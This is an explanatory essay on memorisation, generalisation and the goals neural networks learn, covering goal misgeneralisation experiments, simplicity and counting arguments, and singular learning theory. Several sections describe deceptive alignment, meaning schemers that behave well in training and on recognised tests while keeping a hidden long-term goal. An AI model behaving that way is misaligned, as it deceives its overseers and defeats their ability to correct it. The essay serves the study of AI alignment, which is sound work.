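# What memorisation and generalisation reveal about the goals a neural network has learned

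## Memorising, generalising and having a goal

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts from random weights, feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the network fits its examples, but it may do so by memorising them, by learning a general method that also works on new cases, or by a mixture of the two. Training measures only the error in the outputs, so a low error doesn't show which of these has happened.

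An agent may likewise do well throughout training and then pursue a goal its developers never intended when circumstances change. Some AI safety researchers hope that knowing how much a network has memorised, and how much it computes, will help them predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations.

### A table and a rule

Suppose a network is trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums, counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately, and the training examples include 3,000 of them. The network could score perfectly on those 3,000 by storing a table with one answer per pair. This is memorisation, which means getting training cases right by storing something specific to each case that does not help on new cases. If 36 + 59 is not among the 3,000, the table has no entry for it, and the network will get it right only by luck.

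The schoolbook method is to add the ones, carry a 1 if they come to ten or more, and add the tens. A network that works this way contains a general algorithm, a procedure that uses the same parts to compute the answers to many cases, including cases that weren't in training. It gives 95 for 36 + 59 whether or not that pair was among the 3,000 it was trained on.

Nobody could tell the two networks apart by their scores on the training sums. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100. A model that returns the right 31-digit number may have stored it or worked it out. The paper therefore divides what a model retains into unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the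 data. The 7,000 held-out sums distinguish the two addition networks, because the one that uses a table gets nearly all of them wrong and the one that uses the carrying rule gets them all right. Small networks have also moved from memorising to generalising during training, with accuracy on unseen cases jumping long after they had fitted the training cases. Researchers call this grokking.

A network has to memorise facts that no rule predicts, such as the name of France's capital or "went" as the past tense of "go". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a mathematical model in which some training labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random, and the learner has to both recover the rule and recall the random labels. Learners with enough spare capacity could do both. A network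 that has memorised many cases may therefore also have learned a good general algorithm, and the memorisation may only reflect the many exceptions in its data. Memorisation and generalisation can also use the same parts of a network. In experiments with mislabelled training examples, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts of a language model that solved unseen problems appeared to be a subset of the parts that reproduced the memorised wrong labels.

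### Heuristics and circuits

A heuristic is a rule that works in a limited range of cases, which places it between a stored case and a general algorithm. One heuristic for addition is "If both numbers are in the forties, the answer lies between 80 and 98." It does more than a table entry because it covers 100 pairs, including pairs absent from training. But it doesn't apply to 12 + 7, and even within its range it only narrows the answer down.

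To see which of these a network uses, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched for the arithmetic circuit in four language models, concentrating on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. The components with large effects formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Single units in this circuit responded to narrow patterns. One, for example, became active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Many units that responded to unrelated patterns each raised the score of 158 slightly,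 and together they made it the highest-scoring answer. The researchers concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

Later work suggests a more complicated picture, in which a memorised table can serve as one part of a fairly general procedure. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path takes the final digits, 6 and 9, and looks up in a memorised table of one-digit sums that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. (When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which the circuit does not do.) The same lookup component was active in astronomical tables and journal citations, wherever the next number came from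 adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, strengthened the case for a general algorithm in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026). It examined Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics. To name the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition module for plain sums and for days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the technical paper behind Goodfire's account, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) add that the model represents the months in a circle of twelve but does the sum in base 10. Reusing one module across these tasks fits the definition of a general algorithm better than that of a heuristic. However, Goodfire had to amplify the module's signals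 far beyond their natural strength to change the model's answers, and it describes its account as incomplete. Even for addition, it takes careful work to determine where a network falls between a lookup table and a general rule.

### Why the data do not decide

The 3,000 training sums do not by themselves favour the carrying rule. Each of the 7,000 missing sums could take any of 199 answers, from 0 to 198, without affecting the fit to the training sums. There are therefore 199<sup>7,000</sup> ways to complete the table, a number with about 16,000 digits, and correct addition is one of them. If training regularly arrives at correct addition, the reason must be inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

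Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either colour or shape is enough to tell them apart in training, so swapping the colours shows which one the network uses. Hubinger reports that networks always go by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to matter more, so the preference varies with the set-up.

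A case can be new to a network without being unusual. If someone picked the 3,000 training sums at random, the 7,000 left out are the same kind of problem. A network is out of distribution when it meets situations that differ systematically from those it trained on, such as when a network trained only on two-digit sums receives 41,306 + 2,877. A bag of heuristics dense enough to cover every total below 199 would pass all the held-out tests but could still fail on this sum. Out-of-distribution cases are the ones that matter for questions about goals, because developers cannot train a system on every situation it will meet in use.

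### What counts as a goal

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are systems that act in an environment. The agent receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. This procedure doesn't require the finished network to represent reward or to aim for it.

A goal here is defined by behaviour, as the outcome that best explains what a competent system steers towards across varied situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, in which a model's behaviour in some setting is consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" it. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco,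 Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal-directed behaviour using probabilities. Let p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) be the probability that an agent follows the path τ if it is pursuing some reward function, averaged over the reward functions it might be pursuing. Let p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) be the probability of the same path if the agent is a device that follows a fixed policy with no aim. The behaviour counts as goal-directed when p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is on average larger than p<sub>dev</sub>(τ).

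This kind of definition would be useless if agents behaved erratically in new settings, as they might well have done. Brown and Young tested for this by placing agents in mazes with pairs of objects and recording which object each agent reached first. They gave every object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>), where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time, although the training had not required such consistency. These are small agents in toy mazes, but the result shows that we can describe an agent's preferences fairly precisely from its behaviour alone.

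Researchers disagree about whether a goal also exists as a part inside the network. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject "goal realism", their name for the view that goals are real and explain behaviour. They hold that patterns of behaviour come first and that talk of goals is a way of classifying them. The behavioural definition is compatible with both positions.

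The intended goal is what the trainers meant the system to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the end of a level, and when they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent out of distribution but pursues a proxy goal. In a capability failure, the system acts incompetently out of distribution and pursues no goal. Reward in training may do little to rule out a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the best possible average score if situations in which the two goals diverge are rare enough in training.

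In one experiment in Shah and colleagues' paper, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training a partner that knew the order led the way. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could see the penalties. Its behaviour fitted the goal of following the partner. An agent with the intended goal would have noticed the first penalty, left the partner and explored. The agent that kept following did worse than one moving at random, which is why many researchers consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than plain incompetence.

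Scheming, or deceptive alignment, is behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for models that do this to gain power for themselves or other AIs. On his account, a schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, and plan to serve that goal by performing well now. The coin agent's behaviour requires none of these, and Carlsmith stresses that goal misgeneralisation alone is not scheming. A schemer's goal is still a proxy goal under the definition above, since pursuing it earned the reward. It is especially hard to detect, because the model would also behave well on any test it recognised as a test.

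### Three outcomes and three views

Suppose an investigator learns that a model relies little on memorisation. Out of distribution, the model may show no coherent aim, pursue a proxy goal, or pursue the intended goal. How should the finding about memorisation change the probabilities the investigator assigns to these outcomes?

By Bayes' rule, each new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance of finding so little memorisation in a model headed for that outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the investigator starts with 40% on no coherent aim, 30% on a proxy goal and 30% on the intended goal, and that low memorisation is three times as likely in models that will stay coherent as in models that will not. The probabilities become about 18%, 41% and 41%. Both goals are now more likely than before, but the odds between them are still even. Those odds change only if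 low memorisation is more likely with one goal than with the other.

Three views differ on what memorisation and generalisation reveal about a network's goal. On the compression view, training tends to find the simplest solution that fits the data, so a network that stores little has a compact solution, and its goal is in principle predictable from a good enough account of simplicity. The premise about training comes from Hubinger, who considers it one of two plausible pictures and leans slightly towards it. He expects the outcome to be deceptive alignment, so the goal could be predictable and still be bad. On the heuristics view, which Belrose and Pope defend, networks learn many rules that particular contexts activate, a goal is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour, and the training data are the best guide to that behaviour. On the competence view, which draws on experiments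 by Langosco and colleagues, training varied enough to stop an agent from memorising sequences of moves makes it capable in new settings but can still leave it with the wrong goal.

The views disagree on questions that experiments can at least partly answer. One is path dependence, or how much the final network depends on the order and accidents of training as well as the data. The compression view requires it to be low. Another is whether anything inside a network plays the role of a goal, or whether a collection of heuristics accounts for everything it does. The competence view does not depend on the answer, but it does require that general methods combine as readily with a proxy goal as with the intended one. If that is right, the investigator should stop at 41% for each goal. A supporter of the compression view would also ask which goal is simpler and shift the odds towards it, while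 Belrose and Pope would ask which behaviour in the training data the new situation is likely to trigger.

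## The view that compression makes a model's goal predictable

Storing the answers to 3,000 training sums takes about 23,000 bits, because each answer has 199 possible values and so needs between 7 and 8 bits. A short program for column addition might take only a few hundred bits. According to the compression view, if training tends to find the shortest description that fits the data, a network trained on enough sums will learn to add, and someone who knows the data and can measure the length of descriptions can predict this without looking inside the network.

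The same reasoning applies to goals. An agent could do well in a million situations by storing a million correct actions, or by storing a description of one outcome and a general method for bringing it about. When the situations vary a lot, the outcome and method take far less space than the list of actions. Pressure to compress would then push the network towards having something like a goal, specifically the simplest one that earned the reward. A developer would predict this goal by listing the goals that fit the training data and picking the simplest. It might be a goal that nobody wants, but the developer would know about it in advance.

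### High and low path dependence

Such a forecast works only if training reliably produces much the same solution. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two extremes. With high path dependence, two training runs on the same data can produce networks that agree on every training case but behave differently on other inputs, so a forecaster has to know what each network learned first and how later training built on that. With low path dependence, the runs converge on essentially the same solution, and a forecaster needs only the data and a measure of simplicity. Hubinger accepts that training may fall anywhere between the two.

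As evidence for high path dependence, he cites experiments with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers gave many copies the same additional training, and the copies sometimes generalised in the same way and sometimes in completely different ways. Results can vary even more in reinforcement learning, where a model may learn the task in one run and almost nothing in another run with an identical set-up.

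As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking. Since the networks always ended up with the exact arithmetic algorithm, he infers that what happened in the long period before it did not matter. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent, the standard training procedure, with drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw fits the data. The two methods found the same functions with similar probabilities. If that holds generally, the outcome depends mostly on how many settings of the weights produce each function, and little on the route training takes.

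Grokking supports this view less than it appears to. A listener pointed out that the networks in Hubinger's example were trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and that grokking did not happen without it. Hubinger suggested that the penalty might supply the preference for simplicity, or that without it too little error remains to change the network. The convergence may therefore depend on this training method. Also, only one short rule fits the arithmetic, whereas several goals of similar length may fit an agent's training.

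### Three models that fit training perfectly

Hubinger considers what happens when training becomes extremely thorough, with developers repeatedly finding situations in which the model goes wrong and adding them to the training. For instance, they would soon discover the agent's mistake in Langosco and colleagues' experiment by moving the coin. A model that passes every such test must understand exactly what its trainers want, and Hubinger describes three kinds of model that could pass.

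An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of doing whatever some source specifies, such as the wishes of a particular person, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is. Hubinger compares the corrigibly aligned model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works as long as that is its mother. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, behaves well only to protect some unrelated long-term goal from further training.

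Hubinger compares the models' complexity by dividing each into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a planning procedure, and a goal. All three kinds need roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so any difference in complexity must come from the goal. The internally aligned model has to store a full description of the intended goal. The corrigibly aligned model has to store a description of that goal's source that is precise enough never to pick out the wrong one. The schemer can store the simplest possible long-term goal, such as gold coins, and work out what its trainers want whenever it needs to. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the descriptions the first two models store get longer, while the schemer's stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that for a sufficiently complicated intended goal, the schemer is the simplest model that fits.

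The schemer does have to reason more each time it acts, so a training method that favoured fast computation would be less likely to produce it. Hubinger doubts that developers will use such a method. In a translation experiment with networks of different sizes, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text. He thinks this suggests that real-world data are simple to describe but not necessarily quick to compute, and he expects developers who want capable models to give up speed for simplicity.

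He reaches the same conclusion for high path dependence, but by a different argument. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxy goals, and later it learns that it is in training. Perfecting the proxies would take many small steps, each helping less than the one before. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal takes a single small change, which immediately gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about what its trainers want. The schemer's goal is then whichever proxy happened to take hold early, so a developer could predict the goal from the data and a measure of simplicity only if path dependence were low.

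### How much a simple goal saves

A schemer has to know what its trainers want in order to act accordingly. A commenter on the talk argued that the schemer's world model must therefore contain a full description of the intended goal and some way of pointing to it. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal, so the schemer would no longer have the advantage of a shorter description.

Hubinger replied that every capable model needs this knowledge, so it cancels out of the comparison, and that a schemer can construct the pointer afresh each time it acts, so the pointer exists only in the network's temporary activity and takes up no room in the weights. This reply works best if the stored world model is very compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and the model derives everything else as it runs. But an aligned model could presumably do the same with a goal such as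 "do whatever training rewards". Hubinger answers that this goal is ambiguous. It could refer to a number in a computer's memory, to a certain person's instructions or to what that person really wants, and if training is thorough, a model with a wrong reading will lose reward somewhere. A schemer avoids this loss because it acts on whichever reading it expects training to reward.

Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts that could serve as goals, so a 50-bit number can label each one. If the simplest goal that does not lead to scheming has a label of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. The reasoning that scheming requires, such as judging when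 to stop behaving well, might take more parameters than that.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible reason is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other tasks, in which case 50 out of a trillion hardly matter. But if the probability that training picks a model halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, as in the strictest version of low path dependence, a saving of 50 bits would make a schemer 2<sup>50</sup> (about a million billion) times as likely as its rival. Hubinger thinks developers could overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits fairly easily, perhaps by combining several models, whereas 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training. He does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

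Carlsmith points out that the strict version implies training should produce the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that had nothing to do with training. If the simplest goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but the same would then be true of the intended goal, which is also prominent in training.

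The simplicity argument can also favour the intended goal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and his co-authors argue that predicting text is such a simple objective that getting a model to learn the intended goal is easier for purely predictive models than in any other case they know of. The compression view therefore does not imply scheming by itself, because its prediction depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals.

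### Why gradient descent might prefer general circuits

Comparing finished models does not explain how training would find the simple one. Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the essay that defends the heuristics view, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit when the circuit helps with the current training case. In the addition network, it strengthens the stored answer to 36 + 59 once in each pass through the 3,000 sums, and the adjustments for the other 2,999 tend to disturb that answer. It strengthens a circuit that carries a 1 on every sum that needs a carry. Circuits would therefore gain strength in proportion to the number of cases they help with. Small circuits would merge into larger ones, and a general algorithm would eventually replace the table of stored answers. Pope proposed this as an explanation of grokking without having tested it.

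Pope drew one hopeful and one worrying conclusion about values. A system that trains this way might acquire a general tendency to unify, much as human philosophers try to bring their moral judgements under one theory, and developers might be able to point that tendency in a good direction. But nobody knows which unifying principle a system would settle on. People sometimes adopt an ideology or a conspiracy theory because it seems to explain everything, and an AI system might make a similar mistake. Pope also worried that a system could share human concepts while its abilities were roughly human, then replace them with concepts that cover more cases, which would make its early good behaviour misleading.

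The mechanism cannot distinguish between goals that always coincide in training. In the coin experiment, a circuit that steered towards the coin would have served exactly the same training cases as one that steered towards the end of the level. The number of cases a circuit serves is therefore a reason to expect the model to learn a goal rather than a list of moves, but not necessarily the intended goal.

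### The trade-off between fit and complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, turns the preference for simplicity into a formula. The theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. After n training examples, the probability of the region of weights around a particular solution is proportional to e<sup>−F</sup>, where

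F ≈ nL + λ log n.

F is the free energy, and the solution with the lower F is more probable. L is the solution's average loss, or error per example. The learning coefficient λ measures the solution's effective complexity. The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms.

The second term comes from counting weight settings. Around any solution, the share of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>. With n examples, the learner can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, so the share that remains acceptable is about n<sup>−λ</sup>. Taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n. A solution with a lower λ lies in a broader basin, where the weights can be set less precisely without changing the loss much.

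As an invented example, suppose a proxy goal is simple (λ = 5) and fits the training data almost perfectly (L = 0.010). The intended goal fits perfectly (L = 0) but is more complicated (λ = 40).

| Training examples | F for the proxy goal | F for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 276.3 |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 368.4 |
| 36,800 | 420.6 | 420.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,057.6 | 460.5 |

The proxy goal remains more probable until about 36,800 examples, even though the data contain evidence against it from the start. The switch is then abrupt, and after another 1,000 examples the intended goal is about 9,000 times as probable as the proxy. If the two goals diverged half as often, the proxy's loss would fall to 0.005 and the switch would come at about 78,900 examples. If they never diverged in training, both losses would be zero and the proxy would always remain more probable, by a factor that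 grows as n<sup>35</sup>.

In the formula, the odds between two goals depend on the λ and the loss of each. The investigator who had put 41% on each goal after finding little memorisation still lacks these values, because little memorisation may indicate a low λ overall but not the λ or the loss of each goal.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the trade-off to argue that flawless training data may not be enough. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one correct way to behave. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so shortcuts probably exist that satisfy most of the text with far fewer effective parameters. Training could settle on one of these shortcuts. Shrinking the model afterwards to fit on a phone or a robot would make the problem worse, because it sacrifices some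 accuracy to reduce complexity. Some simple patterns in real-world data may also be dangerous. Acquiring resources, for instance, is useful for almost any goal, so a network might learn it thoroughly.

The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but real networks learn by gradient descent. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that training a network for longer is like giving a Bayesian learner more examples. They cite an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a solution that generalised and had a low estimated λ, then settled on one that memorised and had a higher λ. The formula predicts this order, which is the reverse of grokking. The result supports the comparison with Bayesian learning in one small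 setting, but the solutions were ways of making predictions, not goals.

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), objects that a low λ does not guarantee a simple function. He describes a 15-parameter curve-fitting learner in which complicated curves have more redundant parameter settings than simple ones, so by the formula it prefers the complicated curves. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of *You Are What You Eat*, replied that λ measures how efficiently a particular network represents a function and was never meant to measure the function's own complexity. Skalse does believe that real networks favour simple functions. He thinks that a function's chance of arising from random weights falls exponentially with its complexity, and that gradient descent behaves much like a random draw among the weights that fit the data. He therefore accepts the premise that the compression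 view needs but rejects deriving it from λ. The exchange also implies that a developer cannot judge λ by how short a goal sounds in English, because "fetch the coin" and "run to the end" may each be simple or complicated for a network, depending on how it is built.

### Beyond the training distribution

Singular learning theory assumes that every case, in training and afterwards, comes from the same source, which is a more serious limit for predicting goals. A developer who trains a network to recognise animals in outdoor photographs can use the theory to estimate the network's errors on more outdoor photographs, but not on indoor ones.

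Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq, tries to remove this assumption with ideas from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. The method in effect halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, then updates the weights as data arrive. No computer could carry it out in full. If a program of K bits generates the correct answers, the method's total error will exceed the unavoidable error by at most about K bits, however long the sequence and even if new cases look nothing like old ones. The compression view is in a sense the hope that neural networks approximate this ideal.

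Bushnaq proves a similar guarantee for a Bayesian learner that uses a neural network. Choose any setting of the weights w and any tolerance ε. Over n cases,

total error ≤ (total error of w) + nε + C(w, ε),

where C is the number of bits needed to single out, among all possible weights, those whose outputs match the outputs of w to within ε on every possible input. C plays the part that λ log n plays in singular learning theory. The difference is that singular learning theory requires a close match only on average over the training distribution, which is easier to achieve, so C will usually be larger. Bushnaq leaves open how much larger it is in real networks.

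The guarantee limits the total amount of error but not where it occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some w makes no errors and the other two terms come to 1,000 bits. The learner could predict perfectly throughout training, then guess at random on the first 1,000 yes-or-no questions of a new kind, and still satisfy the guarantee, since each random guess adds one bit of error. The guarantee also requires the learner to keep receiving correct answers and updating on them. An AI system whose weights stay fixed after training is not corrected in this way, and a single mistake about its goal might be enough to cause harm.

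It is also uncertain how closely networks resemble the ideal. Goodfire's post conjectures that some networks favour roughly the same solutions as a learner that works with short programs. Bushnaq expects this to fail for many architectures, and has not managed to prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning in steps. Even a perfect match would not make the goal safe. Some theorists speculate that the shortest program behind a set of data might simulate a universe whose inhabitants supply the right answers for their own purposes, though Carlsmith gives such arguments little weight.

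### Predictions and possible refutations

If the compression view is right, networks that train on the same data from different random starting weights should pursue the same goal out of distribution. Stable differences between such networks would be evidence against the view, especially if longer training did not remove them. The varied results with BERT are already a problem for it, at least for brief fine-tuning of a pretrained model.

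In a related test, Xu, Westover and colleagues give a model one of two behaviours before training it. The behaviours agree on all the training prompts but diverge on a separate set of evaluation prompts, which they use to check whether the trained model still shows the behaviour it started with. With low path dependence, the starting behaviour should not affect the result, and the model should end up with the simpler one. If models generally kept their starting behaviour, a forecaster would need to know their history.

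The view also predicts which goal a network will learn, but testing this requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the result. Calling a goal simple because training chose it explains nothing. An experimenter could estimate λ for a proxy goal and for the intended goal in separate networks, calculate how much data should make a network switch from one goal to the other, and then train new networks on increasing amounts of data in which the goals sometimes diverge. The view would gain strong support if the networks switched goals near the calculated amount. It would be in doubt if networks learned the goal with the higher λ as often as the other when both fitted the data equally well, or if they learned whichever goal was most prominent in training, however complicated it was.

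## The view that networks have heuristics and no inner goal

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope respond to what Carlsmith calls the counting argument for scheming. The argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

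Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Hubinger also counts models in his talk on deceptive alignment, and finds essentially one with exactly the intended goal built in, a larger number that point to a source for that goal, because many equivalent sources would do, and a huge number of schemers.

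Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot generalise. They also deny that networks have the kind of goals the argument counts. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### A parallel argument that networks must memorise

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function here is a complete table that gives every pair one of these sums, whether or not it is correct. The number of functions is

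19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>.

In the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430,096,561</sup>.

The number of possible functions has about 430 million digits, and the number that fit the training data has only about 4,267 fewer. A function picked at random from those that fit has roughly a 1 in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> chance of getting more than half of the other sums right. The network still generalised to problems it had not seen, although by the counting argument we should expect it to overfit, which means doing well on training cases and badly on new ones, as a memorised table would.

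In practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if developers adjust the training settings to the width. This is another problem for the counting argument, which implies that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, most of which are bad.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so training has bad solutions to avoid. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training cases right but scored below 53% on a two-way test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks often had weights close to those of the good one, so ordinary training had passed near many bad solutions without settling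 on any of them.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the faces of a die, because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but not for the angles at which a die could come to rest, because dice almost never stop on a corner. It can also give any event a probability of one half, if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

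*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which set to use.

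The same difficulty arises with goals. We could count goals as descriptions in English, as functions from situations to actions, or as settings of a network's weights, and the share of schemers might differ each time. The essay's author accepts that a count gives some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train the system. A critic replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space, unless we built in specific information that favoured them. The author answered that this reply was itself a counting argument, and gave the example of DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of them would give the animal legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

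### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger responded in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He asks us to imagine a set of points on a straight line. A learner could find the line, or it could memorise the points and do anything elsewhere. There are a vast number of ways to memorise, but there are also many programs that draw the line, because we can take the shortest one and add any amount of text that has no effect. So we can't argue that the learner will probably memorise by counting only one way to learn the line.

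Another commenter's example helps quantify this. Suppose a network is like a one-megabyte file, which has 8 million bits, and a table of the training data takes up half of it. The other 4 million bits can take any values, so 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> files contain the table. A general program that needs only 1,000 bits leaves 7,999,000 bits free, so about 2<sup>7,999,000</sup> files contain it. A file chosen at random from those that fit the data is then far more likely to contain the general program than the table.

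Counting this way amounts to halving a program's probability for each extra bit of length, much as Solomonoff induction does. This correctly predicts that networks generalise, so Hubinger concludes that the overfitting parallel has no bearing on counting arguments for deception.

The weighted count can still favour schemers. A later commenter compared a model whose program includes "the goal is helpfulness" with one whose program includes only "the goal is" and takes whatever comes next in memory as its goal. The second program is shorter, and its goal can vary. On this account, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, so the count depends on how many bits shorter a schemer's program is, which nobody knows.

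One reviewer of the essay asked what counting the possibilities added once some had far more weight than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it comes up heads about 60% of the time. The reviewer also pointed out that Langosco and colleagues stopped their agent from ignoring the coin in its game by moving that coin in a small percentage of training levels. Countless strange policies would have fitted the new levels too, but training did not produce any of them.

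### Belrose's answers and Turner's criticism

Belrose defended the original count. She thinks the counting argument is most naturally read as counting functions, and the number of functions on a finite set of sums is well defined. She also denied that Hubinger's alternative is neutral, because giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption about which programs are likely. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows from treating each bit of the program evenly, and Belrose conceded that this part of the dispute might be about terminology.

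Her main objection is that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. We would therefore have to count weight settings, and the claim that more of them lead to scheming than to honest behaviour is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger agrees that researchers do not understand the space of weights well enough to count effectively there. He says he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely, but still thinks this basic style of reasoning is sound.

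Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism. Two of his earlier papers used counting arguments to conclude that AI systems would tend to seek power, and he now considers those arguments irrelevant. He thinks the mistake is to count functions without asking how many weight settings produce each one, whereas Belrose blames the principle of indifference in general. A sound argument would have to estimate what volume of the space of weights leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that compute the same function. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent and random draws of weights favour similar functions, which suggests that this volume would be a more relevant quantity, but nobody has estimated it for scheming.

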